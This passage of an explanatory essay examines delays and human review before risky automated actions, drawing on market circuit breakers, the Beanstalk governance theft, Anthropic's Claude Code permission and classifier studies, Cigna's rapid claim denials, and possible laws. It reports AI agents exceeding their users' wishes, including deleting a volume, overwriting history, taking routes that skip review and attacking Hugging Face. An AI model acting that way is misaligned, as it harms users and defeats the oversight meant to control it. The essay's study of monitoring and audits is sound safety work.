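China's experience was very different. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index reached both limits that afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

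### Do halts make people rush?

China's regulator blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders who see a halt approaching hurry to sell before it and so help to bring it on. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In a simplified version, suppose that selling now means accepting a price d lower than a patient seller would get. Let h be the chance of a halt and k the loss from being unable to sell during it. Selling now is better when

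d < h × k

With d at 1% and k at 6%, a trader should sell once h, the chance of a halt, is above one in six. Each sale pushes the price down and raises h for everyone else. This is close to Schelling's burglar problem, since people act early out of fear of what others are about to do.

*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) provides some evidence for this effect. It studied Taiwanese shares, which could move only a fixed percentage in a day. Prices clearly sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there were only weak signs of this near the lower one. The weak result near the lower limit is hard to square with the usual explanation, which is panic. A daily price limit also isn't quite the same as a halt.

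In the United States, by contrast, a working group of exchanges and market firms reviewed the March 2020 halts and concluded that they had calmed the market, with no clear magnet effect. However, the group's members run or use the system, and on three of the four days the index had fallen 7% within about five minutes of opening, which left little time for a rush to sell before the halt. Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) examined pauses in single shares. It found that pauses broke price trends and helped traders find a new price, but prices swung more afterwards instead of settling. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

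China's four days fit the theory but don't prove it. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, so people had other reasons to sell. The index fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. The design was still poor, because moves of 5% had been fairly common in China the previous summer and an ordinary bad day could set off the halt. The halt and the closure were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two American limits, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the halt had good reason to do it at once.

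The same thing could happen with software. A team that knows a release freeze begins at 5:00 p.m. on Friday may push through half-checked changes at 4:45. A limit that slows work gradually gives people less reason to rush than one that stops it abruptly, and a second, harsher limit should not be set just above the first.

### The Beanstalk theft

A delay can run its full length without protecting anyone. Beanstalk was a financial program on the Ethereum blockchain. Users voted on changes to it, and their voting power depended on how much they had deposited. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect immediately, provided it had been submitted at least a day earlier.

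On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals, one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine and the other to hand Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. Both were public, but nobody stopped them. The next day, after the required wait, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, a loan taken and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The attacker deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposals, emptied the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept somewhat under half.

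The one-day wait came before the vote, and the vote took effect immediately. Throughout that day the proposals had almost no support, so a user who saw them had little reason to worry. A wait after the vote would have been far more useful, because everybody could have seen that a theft had been approved and was about to happen. It also helps to stop voting power from changing hands at the last second, for example by counting only deposits made before the proposal.

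Neither change would have been enough on its own, because thousands of people could have read the proposals but it was nobody's job. An organisation that relies on a cancel window should name the person on duty, alert them when a hold begins, and let them stop the action without anyone else's agreement. It can also start the countdown only when that person confirms they have seen the alert. If Beanstalk had worked that way, the attacker's one-day countdown would not have started until someone had confirmed seeing an alert about the proposal.

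## Checking that reviewers use the time

A reviewer who has seen the alert can still approve the action without reading it. The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for whole pieces of work.

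Most commands are harmless, so the 97% is as ambiguous as the 93% discussed earlier. Prompts and plans also aren't quite comparable, because people can reject a plan just to have the work done another way. To find out whether users were checking the commands, someone had to insert bad ones.

### A dangerous command in the queue

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

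The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, which is the 13.6% catch rate used earlier. Anthropic's *auto mode*, which uses an automated classifier instead of the user to review each command, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention after a long run of requests that were nearly all fine. But fatigue from the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Automation bias may explain some of those early approvals, since a person can trust the machine from the first prompt. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their jobs, and others may not have understood the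 command. So a firm that cuts its prompts from 200 a day to ten shouldn't assume that people will read the ten.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its testers had nothing at stake, so an engineer protecting the company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or whether the classifier's developers had seen the dangerous commands beforehand. An independent team should repeat the experiment. But even if real reviewers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss more than half.

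Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

People signed off on computers' decisions without reading them long before AI agents existed. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, one of Cigna's doctors signed the denial.

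According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. That July, Cigna (2023) published a longer defence, which describes the process as a way to pay doctors faster for relatively cheap procedures. It also says the process automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, that its denials are less than 1% of all claims, and that it is simple sorting technology, not AI. Those figures may well be right, but they don't show how long a doctor looks at a claim before denying it.

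Patients sued Cigna in California, state regulators began to investigate, and the chair of a House committee wrote to the company, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). In 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit go ahead. The patients' insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because its doctors were the ones using the software. The judge disagreed that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a ruling at this stage only settles whether the claims are plausible enough to continue.

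Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that the process is an "algorithm". The two sides were still taking witness testimony in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a second class action over the same process was under way in Connecticut.

A longer wait would have done little for these patients. Former employees say the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing the patient's records, so a ten-minute hold on each batch would have left them looking at the same list. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled. Counting complaints is a poor way to find out whether reviewers are doing their job. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would have heard about few mistakes.

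### Replace the reviewer, or ask about larger matters

Anthropic concluded from its figures that a classifier should handle most approvals, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Auto mode goes back to asking a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The same figures also support asking people less often and about larger decisions, since users seem to engage with plans.

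The experiment gives some support to replacing the reviewer. The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers had stopped 137 (about 15%) of those it blocked, but only 6 (about 5%) of those it missed. Using both checks in sequence would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers who pay this little attention therefore add almost nothing to the classifier, partly because they tend to catch the same commands.

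The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On ordinary work, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 commands.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the change's history. The user knew what they had meant and could have corrected this mistake in seconds. This suggests asking people about their intentions, with questions such as "Did you want to erase the earlier versions?", and leaving software to judge whether a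 command is technically dangerous.

To choose between the two approaches for a given kind of action, an organisation needs to know how often people catch harm in a plan. The 39% rejection rate doesn't measure this. To measure it, someone would have to put the same harmful step into a plan for some users and into a command prompt for others, and count how often each group stops it. If users catch half of the harmful steps in plans and 14% in prompts, their time is better spent on plans. If they catch 14% in both, users were rejecting plans mostly as a matter of taste.

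Which errors each check misses also matters. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful commands would cost $1,000 each and the other ten $100,000 each. A classifier that stops only the 90 cheaper ones catches 90% of the harmful commands and saves $90,000. A reviewer who stops only two of the expensive ones saves $200,000.

A plan may also omit the harmful step. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after a credential failed during a routine job, so no plan written beforehand would have mentioned the deletion. Some check has to happen at the moment of the action. A classifier can do this for most actions, but Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

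### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Anthropic's designers remove the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision. Human reviewers, by contrast, usually see the agent's explanation first and often see little else.

One remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which makes people reason about a problem before they can see the machine's recommendation. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such measures can make people rely less on wrong advice from an AI, though they often make the system somewhat harder to use.

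A small model shows why the order could matter. Let i be the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer would recognise without the agent's explanation, and d the share of those objections that they drop because the explanation sounds convincing. Then

catch rate = i × (1 − d)

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the explanation would object to 40% of harmful decisions (i = 40%). If they read the explanation first, they might never form three out of four of those objections, which leaves a catch rate of 10%. If they write down their own judgement first and later drop only one in four objections, the catch rate is 30%. These figures are invented. In this example, neither order can raise the catch rate above 40%, because the reviewer doesn't recognise the other 60% of harmful decisions as harmful.

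*Who Thinks First* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether required effort does more than an equal wait. In the study, 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI, and some had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. The rest had a chatbot that at first only offered guidance. In the *Engage-to-Unlock* group, it would write text once the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it. In the equal-wait group, each person got this feature after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written.

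Everyone then judged eight AI-generated passages without help from the chatbot. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

| | Chatbot from the start | Equal wait | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the chatbot | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Flaws found and correctly identified | 38% | 45% | 44% |
| Time spent judging the passages | 22 minutes | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |

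Required engagement did not help people catch more errors than an equal wait did, and the gap between 38% and 44% could be due to chance. But the Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages about three minutes sooner than the equal-wait group, with similar accuracy.

The comparison with the equal-wait group is less reliable than the others because Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Because of a timer fault, 14 of its 94 members also never got the feature when they should have. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose model ran the chatbot.

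Still, the equal-wait group shows that a fixed wait doesn't guarantee much work from the people waiting. Of the 60 people who got the feature before they finished, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing. Greying out an approve button likewise delays reviewers without ensuring that they use the time.

More time would probably not have helped participants catch the errors they missed. They had no time limit, had the sources in front of them, and spent more than two minutes on each passage, but they still failed to spot about half of the flawed ones.

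This was a writing task, so any lesson for approvals is a guess. A gate could first show the reviewer the command and the service's own records, and ask a question that can only be answered by reading them, such as when somebody last used the table. The agent's explanation and the approve button would appear after the reviewer answered, and the service could check the answer against its records. If the question is always the same, people will learn to copy the date without thinking. Some will have an AI fill it in. The extra step is therefore best kept for a few important actions, with questions that vary.

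### Caps on workload and bans on batch approval

Other proposals would limit reviewers' workload. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that AI output will keep growing while people's capacity to check it will not, so organisations working where errors have severe consequences should limit AI output to what people can review. He proposes a daily cap on the number of cases each reviewer may approve, a ban on approving cases in batches, and a delay before the approve button works. The paper is theoretical, has no data of its own and has not been peer reviewed. Naito heads a company that sells advice on AI governance.

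If a proper review takes 5 minutes and a reviewer should be busy for no more than 80% of an eight-hour shift, the cap is about 75 reviews a day. With a cancel window, a cap would do harm, because the 76th request would go ahead unreviewed. A cap also doesn't stop a reviewer from clearing all 75 requests in five minutes.

A ban on batch approval would have ruled out signing 50 denials in ten seconds. On its own, it might have replaced one click with 50 quick ones, particularly if the monthly scorecards had continued. The ban should be worded to prevent reviewers from approving items they haven't opened, while still letting them see an agent's five payments of $450 side by side.

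### Planting known errors

Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective. An organisation can test how much control its reviewers really have by planting errors among the requests they normally review, as Anthropic did.

The auditor bases the planted proposals on past mistakes and near misses, such as a deletion request that describes a live table as an old copy. The planted proposals arrive through the usual channel and look like real ones. The service must discard them whatever the reviewer answers, so that an approval does no harm. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not when.

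Planted errors also have to be rare. If one real proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the auditor makes one in ten harmful, reviewers will soon expect errors and look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate will be too high. One in 100 seems a reasonable compromise. Ten reviewers who each handle 75 proposals a day would together see seven or eight planted errors a day, and it would take about 32 working days to collect 240.

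For every proposal, planted or real, the system should record how long the reviewer had it open, what evidence they looked at, and what they decided. Time is mainly useful for showing that a review didn't happen. At four words a second, a 200-word request takes 50 seconds to read, so someone who approved it in five seconds can't have read it. Someone who took five minutes may have read it twice or been away from the screen. The auditor should also count the harmless proposals that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer can catch every harmful proposal by refusing everything.

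Half of the planted errors could include a false claim of urgency, such as a note saying that customers can't log in until somebody approves the change. Both attackers and stressed colleagues write messages like that. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors without the note and 10% with it, the organisation might require a second reviewer for any request described as urgent. It should never run this test during a real outage, because a false alarm could distract people from the repair.

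Finally, the auditor can compare the hold with no hold at all, since automatic checks and observant colleagues may stop some harmful actions anyway. Using dummy data, the auditor lets a random half of the planted errors skip the hold and counts how many are still stopped in time. If the other safeguards stop 15% and adding the hold raises that to 30%, the hold stops about 15 more in every 100 harmful proposals.

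### How many planted errors an audit needs

A handful of planted errors can't tell a catch rate of 15% from one of 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

planted errors, where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ at 0.15 and p₂ at 0.30,

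n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

or roughly 120 in each group.

That assumes every planted error is a separate piece of evidence, but 12 results from one careless reviewer are largely the same evidence 12 times. Suppose the auditor gives one set of reviewers a new screen and another set the old one. If k reviewers in a group each get m planted errors, they are worth only

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

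separate ones, where ρ measures how much reviewers differ and runs from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.1, 20 reviewers per group need 14 planted errors each, or 280 in all, to be worth 120. Ten reviewers per group can never get there. However many errors the auditor plants, their results are worth fewer than 100.

A small team can avoid most of this problem by giving every reviewer both screens in random order, so that each person is compared with themselves. A much smaller test can also be useful if reviewers do badly. If they miss all of the first 16 planted errors, their catch rate is probably below about 17% (with 95% confidence, if the misses are independent). That is less than the 17.5% at which the hold on database deletions broke even in the earlier example.

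The results are much better for judging the hold than for judging individual reviewers. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 30% has about a one in 12 chance of catching at most one of 12 planted errors. If managers punish people for low scores, reviewers will also start refusing anything that looks slightly odd, which will raise the catch rate but make their work worse.

### Actions that never reach a reviewer

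Planted errors in the review queue measure only what happens to actions that get there. The share of all harmful actions that reviewers stop is

coverage × catch rate

where coverage is the share of harmful actions that pass through the hold. If coverage is 60% and reviewers catch 30% of what they see, they stop 18% of the total.

Coverage can be low because people switch the hold off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. An agent can also find a route that has no hold, as PocketOS's agent did. To measure coverage, the auditor can compare the service's own log of deletions with the list of approvals, since any deletion without a matching approval bypassed the hold.

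Another measure is *detection delay*, the time from the start of a harmful action until the organisation responsible knows about it. In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a detection delay of nine days.

A hold protects only the actions that go through it, and those dates don't show whether one could have prevented the attack. But they do show that a hold's length matters little if nobody knows there is something to review. A 48-hour cancel window could have run out four times in those nine days.

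An organisation can safely measure its detection delay by having someone delete a dummy volume through an unapproved route and timing how long it takes anybody to ask about it. If nobody has asked after a week, closing that route will do more good than lengthening the hold on the official one.

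## Requiring the delay by law or agreement

An auditor who finds a route that skips the delay can ask a colleague to close it. Customers and bystanders can't do this, so they depend on a law, a contract or, between states, a treaty. Most rules on human oversight require that a person be able to decide or intervene, but don't specify how much time the person must have.

### What present rules leave out

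Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article's most specific requirement covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article sets no general minimum time for human review, so two people who each glanced at the match for a second might still appear to comply.

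Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A technical standard could still specify how long the delay should last. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on human oversight was a confidential working document in early 2026, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year.

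Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that such laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. He makes the same criticism of a California proposal for human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is deliberately flexible. American officials have argued that no single level suits every weapon and situation. Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must also review some weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target,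 so an officer who approves each one in two seconds could still be complying with it.

Pledges on nuclear weapons also set no minimum time for a human decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covers actions critical to informing that decision. A nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 calls for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. A president who heard of an attack three minutes before the deadline for responding, and ordered a launch on one sensor's alarm, would not have violated any of these. States could hardly promise a minimum number of minutes, because the deadline depends on when an enemy's missile would arrive, but they could promise never to launch on a warning from only one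 kind of sensor.

### A hold with a number in it

British law does specify a length of delay for bank payments. In an *authorised push payment scam*, a criminal persuades someone to send money from their own account, for example by posing as a builder or a romantic partner. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) cites more than 230,000 such cases in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million. Nearly all of this money moved through Faster Payments, which transfers money almost instantly.

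Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let them hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day. To do so, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must do this by the end of the next business day. It may use the hold only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment.

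Suppose a customer orders a payment on a Wednesday. By the end of Thursday, the bank must have grounds for holding the payment and must normally tell the customer about the hold, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from them. It must pay or refuse by the end of the following Tuesday. The Treasury describes the extra time as 72 hours, but in this case the weekend extends it to 120.

The FCA, which supervises banks' conduct, explains the limits on delaying payments in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, so a bank needs facts, not just a feeling, to hold one. Once it has established that the payment is fine, it must send the money instead of waiting for the fourth day. The bank also owes the customer any interest or charges the hold causes, even if it was right to be suspicious, but not wider losses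 such as a missed investment.

This hold suits its problem unusually well because the bank can get new evidence by calling the receiving bank, and the victim gets time away from the criminal's pressure, which the Treasury calls "breaking the spell". The guidance lets banks use the hold to dissuade a customer as well as to investigate, because a customer whose bank simply refuses the payment may send the money through another bank.

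It is unclear whether the hold has reduced fraud. The Treasury expected a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, but it evaluated a different policy, which has required banks to reimburse most victims since 7 October 2024. The two measures started 23 days apart, so comparing losses before and after can't separate their effects. A presentation of the results, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), lists the law on delayed payments as out of scope.

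The banks also gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how often they hold payments or how many held payments were legitimate. The FCA planned to collect this data informally before consulting on permanent monitoring. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the scam policies for December 2026.

The 2024 law allows banks to hold payments but doesn't require them to, and the evaluation suggests why a company might choose to do so. One firm told Frontier Economics that the prospect of paying victims was "the main driver" of a programme that included holding and releasing riskier payments.

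### Four ways to write the rule

A legislator who wants something similar for AI agents could regulate the time, the workload, the result or the action itself. The simplest clause sets a minimum time:

> The operator shall not carry out a listed action until a reviewer has had the complete proposal open for at least ten minutes.

Under this clause, the delay starts when the reviewer opens the proposal, so a late notification doesn't shorten the review. But a reviewer could open 50 proposals at once and approve them all ten minutes later, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The clause therefore has to count time for only one open proposal at a time. An operator could also avoid the delay by renaming a deletion "archiving", so the list of actions that require a delay should describe effects, such as the loss of a customer's data.

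A second clause limits each reviewer's workload:

> No reviewer shall decide on more than 75 listed actions in any 24 hours.

Under a daily cap on approvals per reviewer, an operator with 1,500 deletions a day would need 20 reviewers to comply. It could avoid this by putting 20 deletions in each request, which would require only one reviewer, or by letting whoever is on shift use several people's logins. The cap therefore needs to define a single action and require logins that people can't easily share.

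A third clause leaves the method to the operator and sets a result:

> Each quarter, reviewers shall stop at least half of the harmful proposals that an independent tester inserts and refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

Operators will be tempted to choose a friendly tester, warn staff when a test is coming, or put their best reviewers on duty that week. Small tests are also less reliable. If each result is independent, reviewers who catch 40% of harmful proposals on average would pass a test with 20 harmful proposals about a quarter of the time, but one with 120 less than 2% of the time. A small operator may never handle enough proposals to hide 120 harmful ones among them. A regulator could pool the results of several small operators that use the same review software, but would learn little about any one operator from the pooled results.

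The fourth clause applies to the service that carries out the action:

> A provider that deletes a customer's data shall keep it recoverable for 30 days, and shall not let an automated system shorten that period.

A clause requiring a delay before deletion would extend the idea behind Railway's 48-hour wait to every provider, and it would work even if no reviewer is paying attention. The clause has to cover overwriting too, because a program could overwrite the data instead of deleting it. It also needs an exception for people who have a legal right to have their data erased sooner. Its main weakness is that it can't be applied to actions nobody can take back, such as sending an email or launching a missile.

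An inspector who visits an operator would find the following in its logs:

| Clause | What logs can show | What logs can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | When the reviewer opened each proposal, what else was open, and when the action ran | Whether the reviewer read it |
| Cap on cases | Decisions per login and actions per request | Who was using the login |
| Catch rate | Which planted proposals reviewers stopped | Whether the tests were as hard as real errors |
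| Reversibility | When somebody requested a deletion and when the data was destroyed | Whether the saved copy works |

The inspector can fill the last gap by deleting a dummy database and restoring it on day 29. The other three gaps are much harder to fill, which is a good reason to require reversibility wherever possible. For actions that nobody can reverse, a catch rate comes closest to measuring whether the delay stops mistakes. A minimum time and a cap are mostly useful for supporting the catch rate, because an operator can obey both without catching anything.

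Logs are also unreliable if the operator can edit them, in which case an inspector should use those of the service that carried out the action. The FCA's guidance lists records for each delayed payment: the grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay, the value, whether the payment went through, and whether the bank had identified the payer as vulnerable. This list would adapt well to AI agents, with the addition of what the reviewer saw and who decided.

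### Exceptions, waivers and blame

Any such law needs exceptions for actions that stop harm already under way. As with the Patriot, these exceptions shouldn't depend on how the system itself classifies the situation. An exception for disconnecting an office computer is safer than one for "urgent defence", because an inspector can check whether the agent did that.

A law that requires a delay also needs a waiver for emergencies it does not list. A reasonable waiver would let a named director suspend the delay for one incident, for up to 24 hours. The director would have to record the reason at the time and report it to the regulator within three days. Waivers can easily become routine. An operator that uses one a week for the full 24 hours is exempt from the delay for a seventh of the time. The regulator should therefore count waivers and inspect operators that use many.

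The law also has to settle who is liable when a reviewer approves something harmful. Htin warns that the reviewer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

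Htin would judge operators and developers by the *Learned Hand formula*, an American test of negligence. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of harm times the size of the loss, or

B < P × L

In the earlier example of deleting a customer table, B is $35 and P × L is $200, so an operator without a hold looks negligent. But this simple form of the formula assumes that the precaution always works. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the hold cost more than it saved, and an operator could reasonably leave it out. A court would therefore need to know the catch rate to decide whether leaving out the hold was negligent.

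The operator chooses the reviewer's workload, screen and deadline, so it should normally be liable for the reviewer's honest mistakes. Employers can still discipline reviewers who become careless without personal liability, and the law can deny this protection to those who knowingly approve harm. The law should also protect a reviewer who refuses an action in good faith, since otherwise approving may be the safest choice for their career.

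Finally, the rule should have an expiry date. Parliament or a regulator could let it lapse after three years unless published evidence shows that it prevents harm at a reasonable cost. Gathering that evidence takes planning from the start. If the rule began a year earlier for a randomly chosen half of operators, researchers could compare the two halves. No such comparison is possible for the British payment hold. But operators who expect the rule to lapse may do as little as possible to comply until then.

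### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose that two firms sell competing AI agents and each makes $10 million a year with proper holds. A firm that drops its holds while its rival keeps them wins $3 million of the rival's profit, because its agents finish sooner. Dropping them also causes an average of $4 million of harm a year, of which the firm pays $1 million and its customers and other people bear the rest. The firms' profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

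| | B keeps its holds | B drops its holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its holds** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
| **A drops its holds** | A 12, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

Whatever B does, A makes $2 million more by dropping its holds, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop them and end up with $9 million each instead of $10 million, while other people bear $6 million of harm. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. In general, a firm gains by dropping its holds when

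g > h

where g is the profit it takes from its rival and h is the share of the harm that it has to pay for. Here g is 3 and h is 1.

The firms might keep their holds without a law if they compete year after year. Each could promise to keep its holds for as long as the other does. Cheating brings a firm an extra $2 million in the first year and costs it $1 million in every year after that, so the promise is worth keeping if each firm values a dollar of profit next year at two-thirds or more of a dollar this year. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other is keeping its holds, and a direct agreement between competitors to slow down may also break competition law.

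States can face a different problem. Suppose that two rivals both require a ten-minute check before an automated system may strike, and each values this situation at 10. A state that shortens the check alone gets 8, since it gains speed but also a higher risk of an accidental war that would hurt it too. Its rival gets 3. If both shorten the check, each gets 5. A state that was sure its rival would wait would also choose to wait, because 10 is better than 8. If r is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is better when

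10r + 3(1 − r) > 8r + 5(1 − r)

which means when r is above one half. These two states don't need a punishment to keep them waiting. They need enough evidence about each other to stay above 50%.

A real arms race could resemble either game, depending on how much the faster side gains. If the faster side could destroy most of its enemy's forces, being the only state to shorten the check might be worth 12 instead of 8, and the states would be in the same position as the firms.

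### Making everyone wait

A law can change the firms' choice by making each of them pay for the harm it causes. If a firm that drops its holds has to pay the full $4 million, dropping them alone brings it $9 million instead of $10 million. If its rival drops its holds, the firm still does better by keeping its own, making $7 million rather than $6 million. Britain's reimbursement rule works roughly this way. It splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks, so both have a reason to stop a scam.

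Fines can do the same, but the fine needed depends on how likely the regulator is to catch a firm. To cancel a gain of $2 million, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed $2 million. If inspectors catch half of the firms that drop their holds, a fine of just over $4 million is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million, which could bankrupt a firm of this size. Better inspection therefore allows fines small enough that a court might impose them.

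Voluntary agreements are weaker because the firms that most need them can stay out. Before 2024, only some British banks had signed a code on reimbursing scam victims. Once reimbursement became compulsory, banks that hadn't signed were more likely than those that had to describe major new work on fraud controls, according to Frontier Economics. They still repaid only 21% to 45% of scam losses, compared with 48% to 94% at the banks that had signed, though some of that gap comes from how banks record claims.

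A common rule also has to reach foreign competitors. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a system on the European market, and to systems whose output is used in the EU, wherever the company is based. Being based abroad therefore gives a firm no advantage inside Europe. But a European firm that builds delays into every product could still lose customers outside Europe to a rival that doesn't.

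Large buyers can act without a new law. A health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy any agent that lacks a hold on irreversible actions, and reserve the right to plant test proposals. Every bidder would face the same condition, so none would lose the contract because its agent waits. In the two-firm example, access to contracts worth more than $2 million a year in profit would persuade a firm to adopt the hold. But the buyer has to want the hold, and a military customer in a hurry may waive the condition. The firm may also sell a faster version to everyone else.

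Verification is the main difficulty with agreements between states. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but they can't detect whether an enemy has cut the wait in its software from ten minutes to two seconds. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their countries' long-range missiles at each other. Neither side could check the other's targeting, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Inspecting the software would reveal how each side's defences work, and a state could replace the program after the inspectors left.

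Physical delays are easier to check. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, reattaching them takes hours or longer, and inspectors or satellites have some chance of seeing it. In a crisis, though, each side might race to reattach its warheads first. This arrangement is safest when neither side would gain much by finishing first, for example because both also have nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

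### The case against a statutory delay

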